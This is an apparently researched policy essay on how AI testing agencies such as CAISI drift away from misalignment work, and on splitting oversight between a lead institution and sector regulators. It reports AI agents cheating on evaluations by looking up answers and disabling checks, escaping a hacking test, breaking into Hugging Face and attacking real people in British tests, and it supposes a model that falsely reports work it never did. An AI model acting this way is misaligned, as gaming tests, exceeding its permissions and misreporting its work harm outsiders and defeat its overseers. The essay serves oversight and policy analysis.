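Raising the credit for misalignment to 0.9 changes nothing, because cyber testing still earns more. This all-or-nothing result assumes that every hour on a task earns the same credit. In practice, the first cyber test of a model probably impresses people more than the fiftieth. If credit grows with the square root of the hours, the agency maximises √(100 − m) + 0.2√m by spending about 4 hours on misalignment. Better recognition can then increase work on misalignment, since raising the 0.2 to 0.6 brings it to about 26 hours.

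The example also makes the two tasks compete for time, though an hour of work can sometimes serve both. When OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test, the transcripts from that test were also evidence about the agents' aims.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started with a purpose broad enough to include misalignment easily. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 to help the department carry out its duties under an executive order from the previous month, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). NIST based the centre's strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) adds that the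 work covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the centre CAISI and changed its task. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also compare American AI with foreign systems and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. The list of tasks does not mention misalignment or loss of control. The closest item concerns backdoors and other covert behaviour in systems from adversary countries.

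A focus on demonstrable risks favours whatever testers already know how to demonstrate, the bias that Holmström and Milgrom described. But a written remit is indirect evidence of what staff do, and an agency's name is weaker evidence. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change, saying the centre kept the same core mission under a new name. A month later Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from reducing long-term risks to innovation and speed. Neither could yet point to much that the renamed centre had done.

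CAISI's later publications support MacKenzie more than its remit would suggest. In December 2025 it published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, in which Hamin and Edelman describe how the centre used an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests. Some models had looked up the answers to hacking challenges on the internet. Others had disabled the checks in a coding test, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on one internal hacking test, and in well under 1% of runs on two other tests.

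The break-in at Hugging Face seven months later was the same kind of cheating. Hamin and Edelman had advised evaluators to look for such cheating by reading their transcripts, which is how Anthropic eventually found its own incidents.

In January 2026 the centre asked the public for advice on making AI agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) names three sources of risk: attacks on a model, planted backdoors, and models that nobody has tampered with but that "pursue misaligned objectives". The centre's new remit, issued seven months earlier, had left out misalignment.

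Both documents approach misalignment through a more familiar subject. Hamin and Edelman treat cheating mainly as a threat to accurate measurement, and the January notice treats misaligned aims as a security problem. Staff may have chosen terms that their superiors would reward, or they may have thought like measurement scientists. Either way, the framing left things out. For example, the notice did not seek general advice on chatbots, so it would not have covered a model that misleads the people it talks to without taking any action.

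Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises one reply to the notice. The reply urged faster work on testing for misalignment and for scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. It shows what some outside researchers wanted from the centre, but it is not evidence that the centre was doing too little.

### The centre's troubles in 2026

In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of starting. Around the same time, according to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science office head Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.

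On 5 May, the centre published a notice announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. It deleted the notice a few days later at the White House's request. Gold reports that the White House made the request because of a conflict with an executive order the president planned to sign. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public.

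The ban on publishing test results, which became known in June, covered reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. It is sensible to keep some test results secret, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals. The case for withholding a study of cheating is weaker, because such a study mostly helps other testers.

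The next director, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. His departure was confirmed on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

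We can infer little about the work from the autumn change of name to CAISSI, because it only followed the administration's new term for AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is likewise the institute's long-standing page on AI under a new title.

The change in who directs the staff is more important. In October Reuters reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November ABC News cited two former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could get the centre more attention and money.

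The agency's work could shift from misalignment toward cybersecurity, because the new managers would decide which work earns credit and one of them is responsible for cybersecurity. The June 2026 order also favors cybersecurity, since its test for covered models is based only on hacking ability. An informal arrangement also makes it hard to know whom to blame, because the Commerce Secretary remains legally in charge while others give the instructions.

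The centre has little money for any of its tasks. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year and says the British institute has about eight times as much. Gold puts the centre's funding at under $15 million, which may include money from elsewhere in NIST.

The centre's official task narrowed in 2025, but work close to misalignment continued until at least January 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether this work has shrunk since the reports stopped. Departures and a small budget make a reduction likely, but a few of the roughly thirty staff could still be studying misalignment without publishing.

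### Britain's institute under a new name

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks, and gave weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A reader of the announcement would have expected the institute to do less work on loss of control.

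The institute's own publications show that it has continued to work on misalignment. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers. Its May research agenda included work on keeping untrustworthy models under control and on alignment, the effort to give models the aims their makers intend. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. In December it reported that leading models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

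The institute was still working on misalignment in August 2026, weeks after it had lost its parent department. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British evaluation found agents taking unauthorised actions online. Muncaster (2026) writes in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the models attacked real people and organisations. Harming outsiders is a serious failing for an institute that studies containment, but the institute told the public what had happened.

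The British institute's work on loss of control grew after the renaming, but its share of the institute's total work may not have, because the institute also set up a team on criminal misuse. The institute's publications do not show how many hours each subject receives. The comparison with CAISI suggests that budgets, stable management and freedom to publish matter more than whether an institute's name mentions safety, though two cases are too few to separate those causes. The British institute has no more legal protection than the American one, and a later government could still redirect it.

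### The emergency agency inside Homeland Security

In March 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which deals with floods, hurricanes and other disasters, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. Congress had created the department after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 by combining 22 agencies. FEMA's director had reported to the president and now reported to a secretary whose main concern was terrorism.

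Congress had foreseen the danger, and in the Homeland Security Act it barred the department from diminishing or neglecting duties unrelated to homeland security without its explicit permission. But the department gave much of the work of preparing for disasters, including grants to local emergency services, to other offices. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for those services went to programmes focused on terrorism. It also noted that most of the skills emergency services needed were useful in any disaster, so the money was still useful to people preparing for floods.

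Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the following month and killed more than a thousand people. A Senate committee concluded in 2006 that FEMA had been unprepared for a catastrophe that large and had lacked trained staff, money and good leaders. In 2004 FEMA had run an exercise called Hurricane Pam, which simulated a storm hitting New Orleans. Officials then postponed a follow-up meeting because there was no money for travel.

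Drift was only one cause of the failure. Flood walls designed by the Army Corps of Engineers gave way in New Orleans, and state and city officials were slow to evacuate people. FEMA had also performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. It improved during the 1990s under a director with experience of emergencies, so independence alone was not enough.

In 2006, Congress left FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but passed a law that returned most preparedness work to FEMA, barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions, and required its head to have experience managing emergencies. An AI office inside Commerce or the White House would similarly risk being diverted from misalignment if its host focused mainly on cyber-attacks or competition with China.

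### Sector regulators can drift too

Sector regulators' work could also move away from misalignment. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return commits to deadlines for reviewing new medicines. Anyone can check whether it met a deadline, but the harm from a hurried review may take years to appear. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that medicines approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, staff met deadlines partly at the expense of safety.

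A hospital or bank regulator may also never take up misalignment. Its legislature judges it on waiting times, bank failures or, increasingly, growth. A bank examiner who finds a model closing alerts without reading them need only note in the file that the tool is unreliable, and would get no credit for spending a week finding out why.

Sectoral regulation has a real advantage in that ten regulators are less likely to all abandon a subject at once than a single regulator is to abandon it. But that helps only if some of them have started work on it. Neglect is also harder to see in a regulator that never took up the task. Journalists noticed CAISI's troubles because it had a founding purpose, a website and a series of reports that stopped. No one would notice if a bank supervisor didn't publish a study of misalignment that nobody had requested.

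### Four ways to limit drift

Congress could use the law that creates a testing centre to protect it against drift. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the June text of the bill to put CAISI into law, includes none of the main protections.

| Protection | What the June text provides |
|---|---|
| Loss of control named as a duty | Duties that name misuse, cyber-attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
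| A reserved budget for misalignment | $20 million a year, with no share set aside |
| Compulsory public reports | Publication if the director thinks it appropriate |
| A fixed term for the director | Appointment by the Commerce Department, with no term |

The text would correct one problem from 2026 by requiring the White House to include the director in its interagency meetings on AI. It would also rename the centre again, although a clause at the end still uses the 2025 name.

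Naming loss of control in the statute would give auditors and congressional committees a duty to check whether the agency is working on it, and would make it harder for a secretary to issue a list of tasks that omits it. But the Homeland Security Act contained an explicit warning against neglect, and that did not stop FEMA's decline. The statute should also name misalignment, because a law that named only loss of control would not cover a model that falsifies hospital records but is easy to switch off.

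A reserved budget would do more, as the example of the hundred hours suggests. Thirty per cent of $20 million is $6 million a year, more than half of what ABC News says the whole centre receives now. The weakness of a reserve is that it depends on how the agency labels its work. The agency in the example gains 0.8 points for each hour of cyber testing it records as misalignment work, and honest officials could disagree about which category the study of cheating belongs in. The reserve could also become a ceiling, since the agency has no reason to spend a thirty-first hour on misalignment.

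Holmström and Milgrom's idea of splitting the job would make relabelling harder, because a separate team working only on misalignment, with its own head and budget line, would gain nothing from cyber results. In an agency with thirty staff, a 30% share would give the team nine people. The team would still need the transcripts from cyber tests, where much of the evidence of misalignment has turned up so far.

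Compulsory public reports let outsiders see drift while there is time to correct it. They may also increase the credit for misalignment work, because a committee can praise a published finding or a newspaper can print it. An agency might respond by publishing many easy studies, so a law should specify the questions as well as the number of reports. It could usefully require a yearly account of which models the centre had tested for misalignment, how it had tested them, and how many staff hours it had spent. Dangerous details could go in a classified annex.

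Under the June text, however, the centre could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. These restrictions would encourage companies to share more, but they would also let a company keep evidence of a misaligned model out of a public report.

Recent experience suggests an optional rule would achieve little. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the testing framework it finalised in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. A determined administration might resist a statutory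 duty too, but it would then be openly breaking the law.

A fixed term is the least convincing of the four. It would not have kept Fall from resigning, and it would have protected the director who left in April only if the law had also restricted dismissal, which the courts might not have allowed. A qualifications requirement can also go unmet. In August 2025, FEMA employees complained to Congress that the agency still lacked the qualified administrator that the 2006 act required, because acting heads were running it.

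The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American unemployment figures, has a four-year term. President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, less than two years into that term. The bureau still published its next report on schedule five weeks later. A fixed publication schedule would probably protect an agency's work on misalignment better than a fixed term for its director.

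## Dividing the work between a lead institution and sector regulators

A legislature can use both a lead institution and sector regulators. It can make the lead institution responsible for AI models and the companies that train them, and leave the uses of those models to the regulators of medicine, banking and transport. If a model used in medicine falsified its records, for example, the lead institution would find out why, and the health regulator would make sure that patients still got their test results.

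In practice the two areas overlap. People usually discover a fault in a model while using it, and an order about a model changes what hospitals and banks can do. A legislature therefore has to divide each of the six jobs separately and decide where it wants two bodies to do the same work.

### Which jobs to do once

Many bodies should look for failures, because a hospital inspector, a bank examiner and a developer's own staff may each notice faults that the others overlook. But their reports should all go to the lead institution, so that it can detect faults that occur only a few times in each field. A hospital should have to report a failure only once, to its regulator, which would send the lead institution a copy.

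Assessing models in one place requires fewer scarce experts and lowers the risk of theft. Testers may need a model's weights and training records, and every extra office that holds them is another place they could be stolen from. The argument for a second assessor is that the first may be wrong, and nobody can tell from its report alone. A reasonable compromise is one permanent team with full access and a second team with the right to repeat the tests in the most serious cases.

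One body should set the rules for training. A developer trains one model for all its customers, so it can't follow both a rule for banks and a contradictory rule for hospitals. Overlapping rules also cost money. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) found that contractors' compliance costs in partnerships between government and business in China rose with the overlap between agencies. Sector regulators should set the rules for using AI, because they know the settings where it is used.

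Restrictions can follow the same division, with the lead institution restricting a model everywhere and a sector regulator restricting it in its own field. Some overlap is useful because a bank supervisor who thinks the lead institution is too slow can still protect the banks. Overlap also leads to some mistaken restrictions, but a mistake confined to banks affects fewer people than one applied everywhere.

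In an emergency, one person has to be in command. Otherwise, one agency might tell a telephone company to disconnect a network while another tells it to keep the network running. The government also needs a named deputy in case nobody can reach the person in command.

The traditional view of public accountability favours a single line of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* attributes this view to Finer, who argued in 1941 that ministers' responsibility to the public depends on clear lines of command. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may blur who in the executive is accountable. A law that divides the work should therefore specify who makes each decision. But the lead institution should not be the only body that judges its own failures.

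### When a second overseer helps

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, makes the classic case for keeping some overlap between agencies. Governments regularly try to remove such overlap because it looks like waste. Landau had been on an airliner that made an emergency landing because of a rudder fault, and the pilot explained afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for it.

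Landau thought that government could become more reliable in the same way. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reproduces his argument that each added spare multiplies a system's reliability, so safety need not cost much. Farnam Street reproduces an example by Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist. If each of two independent brake circuits in a car fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit reduces that to one in a thousand.

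An agency may work less well when a second agency shares its task, unlike a brake circuit, which works the same with or without a backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political authority, such as a legislature, that chooses how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies have their own policy aims and choose how much effort to make. Having several can help the legislature when their aims differ from its own, but it helps less if even one agency roughly shares the legislature's aims. Several agencies may then achieve less than one would, because each can leave the work to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Overlap can also be unnecessary if the legislature can take the task away from an agency that does it badly.

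A second body with the same powers is most useful when the legislature expects the lead institution to be captured or to drift. If the lead institution is willing and competent, a duplicate may only encourage its staff to relax. The legislature can reduce this danger by giving the second body a duty that the lead institution cannot do for it, such as repeating a sample of the lead institution's tests.

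Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, stress that overlap and coordination are separate choices. Two agencies can share a task and rarely communicate, or have different tasks and work together every day. Limited coordination may be an advantage in testing AI models, because two teams that agree on a method beforehand are likely to miss the same faults.

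### Illustration: two overseers who miss the same faults

Suppose two overseers check the same models, and each misses 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But the overseers may both rely on the developer's tests, in which case any fault those tests don't detect will get past both.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of these failures, starting with a 1975 American report on reactor safety. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains a simple way to estimate them. An engineer assumes that a share β of each component's failures has a common cause and the rest are random.

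If n overseers each miss a share p of the faults, and a share β of each overseer's misses has a common cause, the share of faults that all of them miss is about βp + ((1 − β)p)^n. The first term covers faults that everyone misses for the shared reason, and the second covers faults that they happen to miss separately. If each overseer misses 20% of the faults and half of those misses have a shared cause, two overseers both miss 0.1 + 0.1², or 11%. Adding a third overseer lowers that only to 10.1%.

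| Share of misses with a common cause | One overseer | Two overseers | Three overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| One tenth | 20% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Half | 20% | 11% | 10.1% |
| Nine tenths | 20% | 18% | 18% |

Adding overseers can't reduce the chance that they all miss a problem below βp, the chance of a miss they share. If two overseers share half their misses, adding a third would lower the chance that all of them miss a problem by less than one percentage point. Giving the second overseer its own tests and its own access to the model would lower it by nearly six points if this cut the shared portion of misses to a tenth.

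The formula assumes that all overseers are equally good and that misses without a shared cause are independent. It also assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states, that a common cause makes every component fail at once. In practice, a shared cause might affect the lead institution and the bank supervisor but not a team in another country. Adding the two parts also counts some faults twice, though this changes the result by only about 0.1 percentage points in the example with half the misses shared.

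The greatest uncertainty is the value of β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reports a lack of data on common-cause failures even for software in control systems, and nobody has measured β for AI regulators. A government could roughly estimate β by training small models with known faults and recording which faults each overseer missed.

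### Google's hub and spokes

In 2023 the Commerce Department asked for advice on making AI systems accountable. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, proposed what it called a hub-and-spoke model. According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, the hub would be NIST, the department's standards institute, which would give other agencies technical guidance on AI risks. Sector regulators, the spokes, would oversee AI in their own fields. *Google Advocates for Decentralized AI Regulation to Unlock Benefits* adds that Google opposed a dedicated AI department.

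A hub like this could explain to a health regulator why a model might report calls it never made. But NIST does not regulate companies, and most of the spokes have no power over developers. Nobody in the arrangement could have ordered OpenAI to stop its test after the alarm in June 2026.

By 2026 Google itself wanted a stronger central regulator. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a new regulatory organisation for frontier models, which the industry would fund and a federal department would oversee. Existing laws, with some amendments, would cover everyday products such as chatbots. One precedent Google cites is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government commission. The AI organisation could pay market salaries, which would help with the shortage of experts.

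The plan makes one organisation responsible for developers, which the 2023 version did not do. It is less suited to misalignment. Google wants the definition of a frontier model to depend eventually on how much a model could help with cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the definition would exclude a model with bad aims and modest skills. The organisation would check developers' precautions before they launched a model on the American market, so its checks would not have covered OpenAI's prototype. Auditors would send their final reports to the organisation in confidence, and a bank supervisor would see them only if the rules allowed it. Industry representatives would sit on the board alongside independent directors, which makes regulatory capture easier.

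### The regulator and the accident investigator

Aviation separates rulemaking from accident investigation, while most AI proposals combine them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes safety rules and certifies aircraft, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. The board cannot make rules or fine anyone. It determines the probable cause of a crash and issues recommendations, and the transport secretary has 90 days to reply to those addressed to the department. Congress created the board in 1967 with ties to the Transportation Department, then made it fully independent under a 1974 law so that it would be free to criticise the department's rules and inspectors.

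*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes a related division in workplace safety, where one agency sets and enforces standards and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. Freeman and Rossi generally favour more coordination between agencies, but in this kind of case they think the difficulty is keeping the two bodies separate.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic classified their own incidents. These would have been an obvious first case for an AI investigator, which could have demanded the transcripts, published its view of the cause and asked whether any government office should have known earlier.

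Aviation also keeps many near-miss reports away from the regulator. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send them to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Employees of AI developers might likewise be more willing to describe a near miss to an investigator than to an agency that could fine their employer.

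The weakness of this arrangement is that a regulator can be slow to follow good advice. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. That December, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended reducing the explosive vapour in fuel tanks, but the FAA did not issue a rule requiring this until 2008. The board also relies on engineers from manufacturers and airlines for much of its technical work, so it may share some of their blind spots. Its independence is also limited, since the White House dismissed its vice chairman in May 2025, before the end of the term.

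A crash is also hard to overlook, whereas a break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed for months. An investigator of AI incidents would need a lead institution, or its own informants, to tell it when one had occurred.

### Ireland's fifteen authorities

The EU's AI Act lets each member state decide how many authorities will supervise uses of AI, as long as one of them is the single point of contact. Parisini and Dervishaj (2025) compared the states' first choices in *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*. Cyprus planned to use two existing bodies, its commissioners for communications and for data protection. Ireland was among 19 member states that had taken no official step by April 2025.

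Ireland later chose 15 authorities to supervise AI, including the central bank and the Data Protection Commission. FoxxeLabs' *Ireland's 15-Authority AI Supervision Model* describes a bill that a parliamentary committee examined in May 2026. The bill would add a central AI Office to coordinate the authorities, with a target date of 1 August. This design retains each authority's knowledge of its field. But FoxxeLabs complains that the bill did not make clear who would settle a disagreement between authorities, or which authority would lead if a system belonged to two fields, as software that assigns nurses' shifts might.

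Staffing is another difficulty. The Act requires the authorities to have permanent staff who understand subjects including AI, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. Parisini and Dervishaj expect private employers to outbid governments for them. In a country of about five million people, it would make sense for the central office to employ most of the technical experts and lend them to the sector regulators. Parisini and Dervishaj also warn that consulting other authorities is especially hard when a decision is urgent.

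The Irish bodies mainly supervise uses of AI, so Ireland is part of a larger mixed arrangement whose lead institution is the European Commission's AI Office. The Act lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The AI Office can enforce access to that information and must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

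American sector regulators have no comparable office to ask. Still, 30 days is slow for an emergency, and the Irish authority would first have to suspect the model was the cause.

### Making shared jurisdiction work

American government agencies commonly share tasks. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites research showing that the average law gives powers to almost three agencies, and adds that most joint policymaking is voluntary. Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies would remove the need for joint policymaking. After Congress combined many agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, disputes over drug trafficking and immigration continued.

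A legislature can instead specify how much weight one agency must give another's advice. Freeman and Rossi describe arrangements that range from optional consultation to a veto.

| Duty | Existing example | How it might work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| May consult | The environment agency may ask others about a new pesticide | Changes little, because agencies can usually consult anyway |
| Must publish a reply | The environment agency must answer the agriculture secretary's comments on pesticide rules | The lead institution answers a sector regulator's warning |
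| Must follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law | The energy regulator and other agencies' advice on hydropower licences | Sector regulators follow the lead institution's advice on a faulty model |
| Must obtain consent | The Interior Department needs the environment agency's agreement to rules on coal-mining waste | Too slow for urgent restrictions, because either side can block them |

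Agencies also sign written agreements about who does what. These are often under ten pages long, and courts generally do not enforce them. For example, in 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 named lead agencies, set timetables and provided for a single administrative record.

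Agreements between regulators are more promising for sharing information. In 2005 the federal energy regulator and the futures regulator agreed on how the energy regulator could request confidential trading data and who else could see it. A lead institution would need similar terms with bank supervisors, because the transcripts of a bank's AI agent may contain details of customers' payments.

Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. In 2009 American carmakers faced the prospect of fuel economy standards from the federal road safety agency and separate greenhouse gas standards from the federal environment agency and California. The two federal agencies wrote their standards together, and California agreed to accept cars that met them. This took a lot of staff time, which may be one reason joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010.

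The two agencies pooled their data, but each kept its own computer model of costs and benefits. Each could therefore catch mistakes in the other's calculations, although an error in the shared data would have misled both. A lead institution and a sector regulator could likewise share incident reports but run separate tests.

### From one bank's report to a restriction

In this invented incident, a bank, a chain of clinics and a grid operator all use the model from the earlier example, which reports doing work it has not done. The country has a lead institution that can test and restrict any frontier model. The response to the incident depends on six handovers.

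1. On day 1 the bank tells its supervisor that the agent closed 60 alerts about suspicious payments without opening the files. American banks must report a computer incident within 36 hours if it seriously disrupts their business, but closed alerts may disrupt nothing. The handover fails if the bank treats them as an ordinary software error.
2. On day 5 the supervisor tells the lead institution. Supervisors keep much of what they learn about banks confidential, so the report may wait while lawyers decide whether they can share it. An agreement signed in advance would prevent that.
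3. By day 12 the health and energy regulators have sent in reports of calls and relay checks that never happened, and the lead institution connects them with the bank's alerts. It may fail to do so if the clinics bought the model inside another company's software and don't know its name. Every report should therefore identify the underlying model, and the software company should have to disclose it.
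4. Between days 15 and 25 the developer hands over its records and the lead institution tests the model. The developer may blame the bank's instructions, and the model may behave well because it recognises the test. If the testers only repeat what the developer did, they will probably reach the same conclusion.
5. On day 28 the testers send their finding to the official who can restrict the model. Nobody has died, so the official may prefer to wait. In this case the official orders the developer to stop offering the model for unsupervised record-keeping until it has corrected the fault.
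6. On day 30 the sector regulators put the restriction into effect. The bank can go back to human reviewers within a day, but the grid operator may need two weeks to find enough engineers. If nobody asked the energy regulator beforehand, the order could leave the relays unchecked.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the case would probably stop at the fifth handover, because closed alerts and missed calls are far from an imminent catastrophe. The milder power would allow it to continue.

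A chain like this can fail often even when each part is fairly reliable. Acquisition Talk notes that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. If each of the six handovers works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 53% of the time.

A second reporting route near the start of the chain would help. Suppose the bank also reports directly to the lead institution, and that report gets through 90% of the time. The chance that the lead institution hears about the alerts rises from 81% to about 98%, and the chance that the whole chain works rises to 64%. This assumes the two routes fail for different reasons. If the bank never notices the closed alerts, it will send neither report.

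Someone must also decide when to lift the restriction. The lead institution can test the corrected model, but the bank supervisor is better placed to check a sample of new alerts. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to rescind the order once the developer met them. The same rule would suit a milder restriction, with the lead institution and each sector regulator checking separate conditions.

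### Does an exclusive emergency power remove a safeguard?

The FRONTIER Act would deliberately make the Secretary of Commerce the only federal official who could restrict a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. How much protection would be lost by removing this overlap depends on who else might have acted.

Suppose the Secretary fails to act in 20% of the cases that need an order. If a second official could also issue orders and their failures were independent, both would fail in only 4% of cases. But another cabinet member answers to the same president and probably reads the same test results. If nine tenths of their failures had shared causes like these, both would fail in about 18% of cases, so giving the power to the Secretary alone would raise the failure rate by only about two percentage points. A second official would also raise the risk of suspending safe models by mistake.

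States and foreign governments offer better protection because they do not answer to the president and the clause does not bind them. According to the summary from Trahan's office, states could still regulate organisations that deploy or use AI. A state could therefore forbid its hospitals from using a model. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive developers' incident reports, and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day from developers that broke the law's transparency and reporting rules. The European Commission could restrict a model in Europe.

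These powers are much less effective against a model that a developer is still testing in its own data centre, as OpenAI was in 2026. The Secretary might be the only official with a clear power to stop it at that stage, which is when the lack of a second official with that power would matter most.

Letting every agency issue emergency orders would bring back the improvisation of June 2026. I think Congress would do better to leave that power with the Secretary alone and add a fallback. The bill already requires licensed verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Congress could give the Secretary three days to issue an order or explain in writing why none was needed, much as the energy regulator must explain why it rejects advice on a hydropower licence. If the Secretary did neither, the power would pass to a named official outside the department.

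This would apply Ting's point that a legislature needs less overlap between agencies when it can take a task away from one of them. The official who took over would need their own testers to avoid repeating the Secretary's mistake.
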